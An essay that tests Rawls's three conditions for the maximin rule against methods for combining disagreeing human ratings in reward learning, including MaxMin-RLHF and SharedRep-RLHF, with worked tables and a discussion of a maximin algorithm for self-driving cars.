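# Rawls's three conditions for maximin, tested on the aggregation of ratings in reward learning

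## Rawls's three conditions and how models learn from ratings

A person who follows the maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty takes the option whose worst possible result is best. The philosopher John Rawls used the rule to argue for principles of social justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971). He thought it plausible only in special situations, where the chooser has no secure knowledge of probabilities, cares little for gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees, and would risk outcomes under the other options that a person could hardly accept.

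Developers of AI models face a similar-looking choice. They train models partly on people's ratings of outputs, and the raters disagree. Standard training maximises an average, while some methods favour whichever group of raters fares worst, often with an appeal to egalitarian theory. Yet most individual ratings concern answers with little at stake, such as whether a reply to an everyday question should be longer or plainer. Anyone who cites Rawls for a worst-case method should check it against his conditions, which takes some knowledge of both his argument and how models learn from ratings.

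### The original position and the veil of ignorance

Rawls sought principles to govern the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution, economic system and other main institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the thought experiment he used to find them. Representatives of free and equal citizens meet to agree on principles of justice. They work from a list of conceptions that philosophers have already proposed, including several versions of utilitarianism, and compare them two at a time. Each acts as a trustee who tries to do as well as possible for one citizen. Their agreement binds everyone permanently, with no chance to renegotiate.

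The parties choose behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance. None of them knows their own class, race, gender, talents, wealth, religion or aims in life, or their society's history or how rich it is. They do know general facts about economics, psychology and politics, and they know that whatever their aims turn out to be, they will need certain primary goods: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. The veil is meant to make the choice fair. A landowner who knew they owned land could hold out for principles that suit landowners. Behind the veil, nobody knows which principles would favor them, so each party has to consider every position in society as one they might occupy.

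Rawls argued that the parties would settle on two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second requires fair equality of opportunity. It also includes the difference principle, which permits inequalities of income and wealth only where they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

The difference principle is a maximin equity criterion, which ranks distributions among people by how well the worst-off person or group does. It differs from the maximin rule, which a person uses to choose when they do not know what will happen to them. Someone could apply the equity criterion with full knowledge of who gets what. Rawls connected the two by saying that his principles are the ones a person would choose for a society in which an enemy was going to assign that person's place. The parties choosing the principles do not believe in any such enemy, and Rawls insisted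 that they should not reason from false premises. His argument that worst-case reasoning leads to his principles therefore depends on whether the parties' situation makes that degree of caution reasonable even without an enemy.

### The maximin rule at work

Rawls explained the maximin rule with a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars. A person chooses among three decisions but cannot affect which of three circumstances will occur. The last two columns follow from his figures by simple arithmetic.

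| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst result | Average at equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 | 4.33 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 | 4.33 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.33 |

(The revised edition prints the 5 as −5, evidently a slip, since Rawls's comment on the table calls it a gain of five hundred dollars.)

Someone who follows the maximin rule takes the third decision, because its worst result is a gain of $500, while the other two could lose $700 or $800. The table makes the procedure clear, but if the circumstances are equally likely, this caution doesn't reduce the average gain. The third decision has the highest average, at $633 against $433 for each of the others, so someone maximizing the average would pick it too.

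Suppose the first circumstance has a 10% chance of occurring and the other two have 45% each. The second decision then averages $865 and the third $680. Someone who trusts those probabilities and can afford to lose $800 has a good reason to take the second decision instead of following the maximin rule.

### The three conditions

Rawls set out the conditions in section 26 of his book and credited them to William Fellner's *Probability and Profit*. They correspond to three details missing from the example above: whether the person trusts the probabilities, what the extra money is worth to them, and whether they can afford the loss.

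**Insecure probabilities.** The maximin rule ignores how likely each circumstance is, which normally wastes information. Rawls thought the most natural procedure was to calculate the expected gain from each decision and take the decision with the highest. The expected gain from decision *i* is Σ pⱼgᵢⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability of circumstance *j* and gᵢⱼ is the gain from decision *i* in that circumstance. Rawls thought a chooser has reason to set this calculation aside when knowledge of the probabilities is impossible, or at best extremely insecure. He added that scepticism about such estimates is especially reasonable when the decision is fundamental and the chooser has to justify it to others.

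**Little interest in gains above the minimum.** The maximin rule assures a chooser of at least a guaranteed minimum, which is $500 in the table. The second condition is that the chooser cares very little, if at all, about getting more than that. If $500 covers everything a person needs, the chance of getting $1,400 won't tempt them much.

**The rejected options must have outcomes that one can hardly accept.** You can't tell from dollar figures alone whether they do. An $800 loss might make one person lose their home and another skip a weekend away, so the same table can meet this condition for the first person but not the second.

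Rawls wrote that these features work best in combination, and that the paradigm case for the maximin rule has all three to the highest degree. Each feature alone is too weak a reason to follow the rule. Not knowing the probabilities does not by itself make it sensible to give up a large possible gain to avoid a trivial loss. Gambling is pointless for someone content with the minimum, but it is also harmless if nothing bad can happen. The possibility of a terrible outcome is not enough either, since people accept small, well-understood risks of one every time they cross a road.

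Rawls claimed that the original position has the three features to a very high degree. The veil of ignorance removes all knowledge of likelihoods, and the parties cannot even list the possible circumstances. He therefore spoke only of a "relation" to the maximin rule, since the parties know much less than someone reading a numerical table. His two principles secure a satisfactory minimum, and the parties do not want to risk their basic liberties for extra income. The utility principle might under some conditions justify serious infringements of liberty, if not slavery or serfdom, for greater benefits to society. Rawls did not try to prove that it would, and the possibility was enough for his purpose because a satisfactory alternative was available.

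The parties don't have to be timid to reason this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares their caution to buying health or home insurance, which is sensible even for people who enjoy risk. The parties also choose only once. Someone who can choose again later may recover from a bad result, and maximin is then usually a poor strategy.

### What the rule costs when the conditions fail

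Rawls said plainly that the maximin rule is not, in general, a suitable guide to choice under uncertainty, and he supplied a good illustration himself. Let *n* be any whole number, and consider two options:

| Option | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0 | n |
| Safe | 1/n | 1 |

The worst result is 0 for the risky option and 1/*n* for the safe one, so a follower of the maximin rule always takes the safe option. Suppose the chances are even. At *n* = 2 this preference is defensible, because choosing the safe option lowers the expectation from 1 to 0.75 and raises the worst case by 0.5. At *n* = 100 it looks absurd, because the expectation falls from 50 to 0.505 and the worst case improves by only 0.01. The chooser then gives up nearly 5,000 units of expectation for each unit of improvement in the worst case, and this ratio keeps rising with *n*.

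At n = 100, uncertainty about the probabilities would have to be enormous to justify the safe option, because the risky option has the higher expectation whenever the second circumstance has more than one chance in 9,901 of occurring. A person might have no idea whether the true probability is 10 per cent or 90 per cent and still be confident that it exceeds that threshold.

The safe option can become the right one, however, if the same numbers mean something different to the chooser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supposes that the chooser needs 1/n to stay alive, so only the safe option guarantees survival. Now 1/n is enough and 0 is unacceptable, which satisfies the second and third conditions.

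Rawls brought up this table because of a parallel objection to the difference principle. It seems extraordinary that the justice of giving a billion dollars to the better-off should depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. Part of his answer was that such cases do not arise. In a society with equal liberties and fair opportunity, he argued, the larger expectations of the better-off pay for things like training, which contribute to the general advantage, and competition tends to reduce large disparities. This claim may be correct for social institutions, but anyone who applies the difference principle in another field has to show that huge losses for most people in exchange for tiny gains to the worst-off are also impossible there.

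### How Rawls later ranked the conditions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls in his later work gave the condition about probabilities a minor role and rested the argument on the other two. This seems to imply that parties who had some idea of their likely place in society should still prefer his principles to the principle of utility. It also makes the argument depend less on his dispute with the economist John Harsanyi, who held that parties in complete ignorance should treat every position as equally likely and so choose the highest average utility.

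Rawls's later ranking of the conditions matters when they are applied elsewhere. Whether a worst-case rule is justified depends mostly on how good the guaranteed minimum is and how bad the alternatives could be. The quality of the probability estimates does not settle the question by itself.

According to the same encyclopedia entry, the maximin argument mainly supports the equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity. If every option already guarantees those, together with a social minimum, then maximin is not a rational strategy even in the original position. The difference principle, which is the part of Rawls's theory that most resembles training for the worst-off group, therefore gets the least support from the maximin argument and needs other arguments.

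### How a model learns from ratings

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. It can then continue a passage, but it can't reliably answer questions. If given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with more questions about capitals. Developers first correct this by training the model on examples of questions with good answers. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of which answers are better. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 as the standard recipe. Recent models go through many more stages of training, some of which reward answers that a program can check for correctness. RLHF and related methods remain the usual way to train on preferences that are hard to state as a rule.

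Reward learning starts with raters comparing two answers to a prompt and choosing the one they think is better. Suppose the prompt is a question about how to sleep well, one answer is a detailed list and the other is a single sentence, and 70 of 100 raters choose the list.

Developers next fit a reward model, which is a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. The usual method rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which assigns each answer a strength and assumes that

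P(A preferred to B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B).

If the strengths are 7 and 3, raters choose A 70 per cent of the time. In practice the reward model returns a score *r*, the natural logarithm of the strength, and the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

For each recorded comparison, the fitting procedure computes −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. It then adjusts the model to minimize the average of these numbers. If the model is fitted only to comparisons of the two answers about sleep, the best fit is a score gap of about 0.85, the logarithm of 7/3.

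Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter here. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Since raters compare answers to the same prompt, even adding a different constant for each prompt would not affect the fit. The comparisons therefore supply no zero point below which an answer counts as unacceptable, so the reward alone cannot show whether an outcome is one a user could hardly accept.

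The size of a gap measures how consistently raters choose one answer over the other, not how much is at stake. Suppose a second prompt asks about a medicine. One answer gives a safe dose and the other a dangerous one, and 30 of 100 raters miss the error. The best-fitting gap is 0.85, the same as for the two answers about sleep. Rawls's conditions depend heavily on the stakes, but a plain choice between two answers does not show how much harm an answer could do or how strongly raters prefer it. Developers can collect that information separately.

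The last step trains the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. A policy is a rule that gives each possible output a probability for each prompt. The policy writes answers to a set of training prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model is only an approximate stand-in for what people want, a policy that chases its scores too hard tends to go wrong. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. The policy is trained to maximise

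average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. β sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

The size of the penalty strongly affects how often the policy satisfies a minority preference. For a single prompt, the best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model was equally likely to produce either answer about sleep. With β = 1, the policy gives the detailed list 70 per cent of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. With β = 0.1, it gives the list about 99.98 per cent of the time. The 30 raters who wanted one sentence would almost never get it, though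 the harm to them is slight for a question like this.

In the standard setup, each reward applies to one whole response, and the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Lambert notes that developers can model longer conversations, but the basic objective doesn't account for what a person experiences over months of use.

Standard reward learning thus maximises an expectation, which Rawls regarded as the natural default. A developer who trains for the worst-off group departs from that default. There may be other egalitarian reasons to do so, but the maximin argument applies only if the situation resembles the one Rawls described. The person choosing how to combine ratings would have to lack usable probabilities, have little to gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and risk outcomes under other rules that someone could hardly accept. Whether these conditions hold may depend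 on whether the choice concerns a single output, one user's history of outputs or a whole deployment.

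## Two ways to combine ratings: the average and the worst-off group

In the example about sleep, 70 raters out of 100 wanted a detailed list and 30 wanted one sentence. Suppose the raters belong to two groups, one that generally prefers detail and one that prefers brevity. A developer could fit a separate reward model to each group and then decide how much each should count. Standard training fits one reward model to all the ratings, which also combines the groups' preferences, but without anyone deciding how.

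### What a single reward model does when raters disagree

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, worked out what a single reward model learns from a divided population. Let η(u) be the share of ratings that come from group *u*, and let p(u) be the probability that a rater in that group prefers answer A to answer B. A randomly drawn rating then favours A with probability

p = Σ η(u) p(u),

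and the usual fitting procedure pushes the reward model's prediction towards this weighted mixture. If 80 per cent of the ratings come from people who prefer A nine times in ten, and the rest from people who prefer it one time in ten, p is 0.74. The reward model scores A higher and keeps no trace of the fifth of ratings from people who nearly always wanted B. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* calls this an implicit aggregation rule, and warns that it does not represent society's preferences if the raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors.

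A mixture of choice probabilities also differs from an average of utilities, which measure how much each person values an answer. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population with two kinds of user. Suppose 70 per cent value A one unit more than B, and 30 per cent value it ten units less. On average, A is worse by 2.3 units. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, however, the majority picks A 73 per cent of the time and the minority almost never does, so A wins about 51 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher score. If the minority's dislike were a hundred times stronger, the result would barely change, because they already choose B almost every time.

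For one common type of data, Aouad and colleagues prove that the fitted reward is a weighted average of users' utilities in which people with firm preferences count least. Some of those people may have the most at stake, which matters for Rawls's condition about outcomes a person could hardly accept. In a simulation, their new estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. Its guarantee assumes that utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. The example above breaks that assumption, and the new estimator would also pick A there.

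*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging (2026)* argues that averaged objectives systematically leave models under-aligned with minority groups, and recommends keeping the differences between raters visible during reward learning. A developer could follow that advice and then compute a more accurate average, so evidence that standard training neglects minorities does not by itself support a worst-case rule.

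### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

The usual defence of the average objective is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. It does not rely on his claim about equal chances behind the veil. It assumes that each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility and that society's ranking follows the same axioms. It also assumes that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Social utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

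W = Σ wᵢuᵢ.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite the theorem to justify considering only weighted sums of people's preferences about a model's behaviour. Aouad and colleagues cite it to justify using the population average. The theorem does not specify the weights, so a developer who wants equal weights needs a further argument, including a reason to think one person's unit of utility is comparable to another's.

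A rule that ranks options by the worst-off person's expected benefit conflicts with the assumption that society follows the expected-utility axioms. Suppose one option gives Ann a benefit of 1 and Bob nothing, and another does the reverse. The lowest expected benefit is 0 for both options, so the rule ranks them equally. A coin flip between them gives each person an expected benefit of 0.5, so the rule ranks it above both. The axioms don't allow a gamble between two equally good options to be better than the options themselves.

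Someone who gives priority to the worst-off can reply that the coin flip is better because it gives both people a chance, and that society need not rank prospects the way one person would. This dispute matters in practice for language models because a policy is a lottery over outputs. Training for the worst-off group can produce a policy that gives each group its favourite answer some of the time.

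### How MaxMin-RLHF works

Chakraborty and colleagues begin with what they call an impossibility result. They compare the reward a group would get from a policy trained for it alone with the reward it gets from a policy trained on the single reward model, subtracting the KL penalty in both cases. They prove that the difference is at least

constant × ε × (1 − η(u)).

The constant depends on details such as β, the strength of the KL penalty. ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, and is positive if they lie further from those of some comparison group than any other group's do. The guaranteed loss is larger for groups that have more unusual preferences or supply fewer of the ratings.

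This proves that a single reward model fails a distinctive group, but any shared policy, even one trained for the worst-off group, will disappoint someone if groups want different answers to the same prompt. Chakraborty and colleagues accept that learning several reward models does not settle what a shared policy should do. To decide that, they use the egalitarian rule in Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, under which society should maximise the minimum utility of all individuals. They cite Sen rather than Rawls and offer no argument from uncertainty.

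A developer often doesn't know which group each rater belongs to, so the method first finds the groups using expectation-maximisation. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's recorded choices most probable, then refits each model to its assigned raters. It repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Raters who consistently choose short answers, for example, end up in the same group. Each group therefore contains raters with similar tastes, and need not match any group that is disadvantaged in other ways.

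The algorithm then trains one policy to maximise

min over groups of (expected reward for the group) − β × KL(policy, reference model).

In each round, the algorithm estimates every group's average reward under the current policy, finds the lowest, and updates the policy to raise it. Another group may then become the lowest. Comparing the groups this way assumes that their rewards are on the same scale. This objective also protects groups, whereas Sen's rule concerns individuals. Each group's reward model fits a mixture of its members' preferences, so a person whose preferences are unusual within their group gets little protection.

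### What the 2024 experiments found

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small model even then, to write film reviews. Of the simulated raters, 80 per cent preferred positive reviews and 20 per cent preferred short ones. Training on a single reward model produced very positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with opposed preferences. GPT-4 simulated the raters. When the two groups in one pair were equally large, a single reward model predicted 67 per cent of the first group's choices and 70 per cent of the second's. When the first group was ten times larger, the figures were 72 and 42 per cent, so the reward model's predictions for the minority were worse than chance.

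Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won under each group's preferences. Where the two groups in a pair differ in size, the majority is listed first.

| Training | Pair 1, first / second | Pair 2, first / second | Pair 3, first / second |
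|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 / 60.00 | 54.50 / 56.00 | 57.78 / 55.56 |
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 56.00 / 51.97 | 53.73 / 54.00 | 55.85 / 52.62 |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.11 / 45.08 | 53.96 / 45.98 | 56.00 / 45.00 |

The minority gained between 10 and 15 percentage points under MaxMin-RLHF compared with the 10:1 policies. This may overstate the method's benefit, because Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have fitted their two reward models to evenly balanced users, which would make the 1:1 row the closer comparison. Against that row, the second group gains 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points, and with only 50 prompts the smaller gains could easily be chance.

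The majority lost almost nothing under MaxMin-RLHF. Even at the intermediate ratios of 2:1 and 6:1, no single-reward policy beat it by much more than one point for the larger group. This favors the method, but it also means the experiments did not test the case that troubled Rawls's critics, in which a tiny gain for the worst-off requires a large loss for everyone else.

### When the worst-off group is also small

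*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF does poorly when the group it is meant to protect supplies few of the ratings. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's ratings, so a small group gets an inaccurate model, and training then maximises the wrong reward for that group. The bound on the model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If a minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its bound is about ten times as large as it would be if its reward model could learn from all 10,000.

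Groups that disagree about style may all value correct answers. SharedRep-RLHF therefore learns one set of traits from everyone's ratings, along with weights for how much each group cares about each trait. It keeps the worst-group objective.

Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, for each group, the policy based on MaxMin-RLHF's estimates falls further short of the group's best policy than the policy based on their own estimates. The difference between the two shortfalls is at least a positive constant minus a term that shrinks as data accumulate. The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in known features and applies only where the two methods give different policies. It compares policies fitted to one group at a time, so it shows a weakness in how MaxMin-RLHF estimates rewards and doesn't bear on whether anyone should maximise the minimum.

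They also work out what the worst-group objective costs in data, because an algorithm has to learn which group is worst off. The amount that suffices grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap between the worst-off group and its nearest rival, so halving the gap multiplies it by sixteen. (The gap here is a difference in how spread out the groups' ideal answers are.)

In one experiment, both groups wanted correct solutions to school mathematics problems, but the majority wanted them brief and the minority wanted step-by-step Socratic explanations. Style made up 80 per cent of each group's score. The next table shows how often each method's answers beat those of a policy trained on the true rewards when judged by the minority's standards.

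| Minority's share of ratings | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.92% | 29.72% |
| 5% | 4.93% | 25.32% |
| 10% | 11.43% | 28.90% |
| 15% | 30.52% | 24.92% |
| 20% | 31.65% | 22.76% |

In the version published by AAAI in March 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues report that SharedRep-RLHF improves win rate by up to 20 per cent. This matches the result for a minority share of 5 per cent, where the difference is 20.4 percentage points. At shares of 15 and 20 per cent, MaxMin-RLHF did better, perhaps because the minority had enough ratings of its own and using the shared traits only made the results worse. On a film-review task, SharedRep-RLHF did better at every share, by 0.8 to 7.5 points.

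Mukherjee and colleagues call MaxMin-RLHF the de facto framework for fairness among diverse raters, which describes its standing in research. The economics survey, also from March 2026, lists it among several alternatives to pooled ratings and notes that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, observe that services with user accounts know something about who is asking, so they may not need to answer everyone in the same way. Their algorithm learns one policy that responds to a user's group memberships. It guarantees, for every group at once, that the group's members would not on average much prefer any fixed mix of answers over the policy's own. A worst-group objective doesn't guarantee this for groups that are better off than the worst-off one.

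They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For each group, they divided the benefit of the group's best fixed mix of coffees by the benefit the policy gave it. A ratio of 1 means the two were equal, and a higher ratio is worse for the group. The worst group's ratio averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for one mix that no other mix would beat across the whole population. Serving the coffees at random scored 1.12, better than Nash learning, because training for the whole population had made several subgroups worse off. Some of the conflict between groups therefore comes from serving everybody the same thing, so a developer who can tell users apart has less conflict to resolve.

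### Three things called maximin

Worst-group training is usually called "maximin", a name it shares with a rule for choosing under uncertainty and an equity criterion for distributing benefits. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called the rule and the equity criterion "two very different things", and set out to give reasons for the criterion that did not depend on the rule.

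Machine learning adds robust optimisation, which prepares a model for data unlike the data it trained on. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train a policy to minimise

max over α of Σ α(g) L(g).

L(g) is the policy's average training loss on group *g*'s ratings, and the α(g) are possible shares of the groups, which add up to one. The policy has to do well under the least favourable mixture of groups. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so this mixture can always consist of the group with the highest loss alone. The formula therefore minimises the worst group's loss, and looks just like an egalitarian formula.

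If a developer learns that 90 per cent of users will come from one group and 10 per cent from another, there is no need to prepare for other mixtures, but someone who wants to help the worst-off group as a matter of justice has as much reason to do so as before. A group can have a high training loss simply because its ratings are hard to predict, so training loss is a doubtful measure of who is badly off. Ramesh and colleagues mention fairness between groups as a goal, and they concede that their objective may be overly conservative and reduce average performance.

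Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a model that accepts instructions such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, an adversary keeps shifting the mix of instructions towards those the model currently handles worst. The method aims to make the model work across the whole range of trade-offs, rather than to protect a disadvantaged group.

Rawls's three conditions are about the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty, so they apply fairly directly to robust optimisation, where a developer chooses without knowing the future mix of users. They apply to the equity criterion only if someone defends it as what people would choose under uncertainty, as in the original position. *The maximin rule argument for Rawls's principles of justice (1985)* sets out that defence in two premises: the parties would adopt the maximin rule, and the rule would lead them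 to Rawls's principles. The three conditions support only the first premise.

Critics have attacked both premises. Harsanyi, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), thought the original position was a useful analytical tool but maximin was the wrong decision rule for it. According to the 1985 paper, Rawls's account of the parties' task has three incompatible readings, which undermines the step from the rule to his principles. Gustafsson, in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2018), rejects the conclusion that the parties would choose the difference principle.

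In a parallel argument for reward learning, a person who is going to use a model must choose how the developer combines the ratings, without knowing which group of raters they will resemble. Each group is a circumstance the person might be in, and the benefit that group receives is the result. If this choice meets the three conditions, the person has good reason to pick the worst-group objective. Otherwise, its defenders need reasons that don't depend on the conditions, such as those Rawls offered in 1974.

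### The minimum of averages and the average of minimums

Anyone who makes that argument also has to say where the minimum applies. Let R(g, x) be the average score that group *g*'s reward model gives to a policy's answers to prompt *x*. A developer can average each group's scores over all prompts and then take the lowest average:

M₁ = min over groups of [average over prompts of R(g, x)].

Or they can take the lowest group's score on every prompt and then average those:

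M₂ = average over prompts of [min over groups of R(g, x)].

MaxMin-RLHF uses M₁ together with the KL penalty. Chakraborty and colleagues' formula first averages each group's reward over prompts and outputs, then takes the minimum across groups. SharedRep-RLHF follows the same order.

The following scores for a single policy show the difference, assuming that the two prompts are equally common.

| Prompt | Group that likes detail | Group that likes brevity | Lower score |
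|---|---|---|---|
| How to sleep well | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| How to cook rice | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Here M₁ is 0.45, the lower of the two group averages, and M₂ is 0.25.

For a given policy, M₂ is never higher than M₁. On each prompt *x*, the lowest score among the groups is at most R(h, x) for any group *h*. Averaging over prompts preserves this inequality, so M₂ is at most every group's average, including the lowest, which is M₁. The two are equal if the same group has the lowest score, or ties for it, on every prompt.

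M₁ lets good answers on some prompts make up for bad ones on others, while M₂ does not, so the two can favour different policies. MaxMin-RLHF uses M₁, so it protects each group's average over the training prompts. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group on every answer needs a different objective.

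## What is being chosen: one output, one user's history or a whole deployment

Checking Rawls's conditions for a worst-group objective requires first deciding whether the choice concerns single answers or longer stretches of use, because one answer about sleep has much lower stakes than everything a model tells a person in a year.

### Setting up the decision

Rawls's table of gains and losses has a row for each decision, a column for each circumstance and a result in each cell. In a similar table for reward learning, each row is a training objective, such as the average objective or the worst-group objective. The rows are objectives rather than the answers raters compare because the developer chooses one objective, which then affects the policy's probabilities for every prompt.

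The columns represent what the chooser doesn't know. In the argument that parallels Rawls's, the chooser is an imagined future user who doesn't know which group of raters they will resemble, what they will ask, how often they will ask it, or whether other people's use of the model will affect them. The developer, who makes the real choice, knows much more and bears few of the effects.

The cells hold that user's results, which depend on the period they cover. Nearly all the numbers will be small for a single reply, but over a year they may be larger, and a few may be very bad. A natural period for judging an objective is the time until the developer replaces the model, although some effects on a user will last longer.

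Ratings help to fill in the cells. When a rater who likes short answers picks the short one, her choice is evidence of how people like her would fare under each rule, not a vote for a rule from behind a veil of ignorance.

### The three levels

Let b(i, t) be the benefit that user *i* gets from the *t*-th output they receive, with a negative number for a harm. If benefits simply add up, the benefit of the user's whole history is

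B(i) = Σₜ b(i, t).

A deployment to N users produces the list B(1), B(2), …, B(N).

| Level | What counts as a result | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Single output | b(i, t), the benefit of one reply | A long answer for someone who wanted one line |
| One user's history | B(i), the benefit of all the replies a person receives | A year of explanations too advanced for the person to follow |
| Whole deployment | The list of B(i) for all users | Worse medical answers for everyone who speaks a certain language |

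Adding up the benefits of a model's outputs is only a convenience. Five hundred good recipes do not make up for one answer that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, so a developer who uses a sum has to give that answer a very large negative value or handle it separately.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) contains an early proposal for a Rawlsian AI. It describes an agent that maximises the average value people assign to histories, which are whole courses of events, and then a variant that maximises the lowest value anyone assigns. These histories are closer to a whole deployment than to one user's conversations, because everyone evaluates the same history. According to the book, an agent that acts only to help the least contented may not be politically realistic.

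Caution at one level can be harmful at another. Suppose a policy must give Ann and Bob the same reply to each of two prompts, and can choose between a specialised reply and a compromise.

| Prompt and reply | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt, specialised | 2 | 6 |
| First prompt, compromise | 3 | 3 |
| Second prompt, specialised | 6 | 2 |
| Second prompt, compromise | 3 | 3 |

A developer who maximises the minimum on each output chooses the compromise both times, because its minimum is 3 and the specialised reply's is 2. Ann and Bob then finish with 6 each, when the specialised replies would have given them 8 each. Protecting the worse-off person on every output therefore leaves both worse off.

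Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, names this kind of problem, in which decisions that each satisfy the difference principle locally may not satisfy it together. A published response, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), also argues that applying the principle locally is not enough to make a society fair. The problem also arises outside Rawls's theory. Paseau and Saunders (2015), in *Fairness and Aggregation*, point out that two distributions that are fair in isolation can be unfair together, and that two unfair ones sometimes cancel out.

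MaxMin-RLHF avoids the mistake in the example because it averages over prompts before it takes the minimum. That average describes one user's history only if the user asks questions like those in the training prompts and has tastes typical of the group. Someone who mostly asks about a rare illness may have a much worse history than their group's average.

### Raters, users and other people

A rater who picks one of two answers does not find out whether the advice worked, or what it would be like to receive a hundred similar answers. Yet these brief judgements shape a policy that will answer millions of people.

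Many raters are contractors who will never use the model for the purpose they are judging. The worst-off group in MaxMin-RLHF is a group of raters, and it may not match the users who fare worst. People who can't read well, for instance, are unlikely to rate long written answers. If no rater resembles them, no group's reward model represents them, so maximizing the worst-off group's reward can't protect them.

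Some of the people a model affects are neither raters nor users. Suppose a landlord asks for a firm letter to a tenant who is late with the rent. Raters and the landlord may both prefer the more forceful draft, but the tenant has to live with the result. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes data collectors, developers, distributors, users, supervisory bodies and those affected, and treats affected people's ability to take part in design and evaluation as a question of justice.

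In a Rawlsian argument, the imagined chooser has to consider every position they might occupy. If they could turn out to be the tenant, the table needs a column for the tenant. Ratings alone can't fill that column, so the developer would need other evidence, such as complaints or studies of what happened after people used the model.

### A maximin algorithm for car crashes

Philosophers have argued over maximin for single decisions by machines. Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, proposed a procedure for a car that cannot avoid endangering someone. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, then takes the action whose lowest probability is highest. If two actions tie, it sets the tied values aside and compares the next-lowest ones, and if every value ties, it picks at random. Leben added the tie-breaking steps himself. He defended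 the procedure as the one a self-interested person would agree to from a fair bargaining position.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through a case with one passenger and four pedestrians. The car can either slow down but still hit the pedestrians, or swerve into a wall.

| Action | Each pedestrian's chance of survival | Passenger's chance | Lowest chance | Expected survivors |
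|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Swerve | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.97 |

Leben's algorithm slows the car down because the lowest chance of survival is then 0.05, compared with 0.01 if the car swerves. Slowing down raises that chance by four percentage points but lowers the expected number of survivors by 2.78. If these two probabilities were swapped, the car would swerve, although the expected number of survivors would hardly change.

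One of the three objections Leben considered is that survival probabilities leave out other things that may matter, such as how many years each person has left to live. He replied that the algorithm could include them. Another is that the rule rewards people for being fragile, since it protects the person with the lowest chance of survival. But such collisions are rare, and precautions benefit people everywhere else. A similar objection to worst-group training is harder to dismiss, because the group with the lowest measured reward constantly steers the training, which gives raters a reason to appear dissatisfied.

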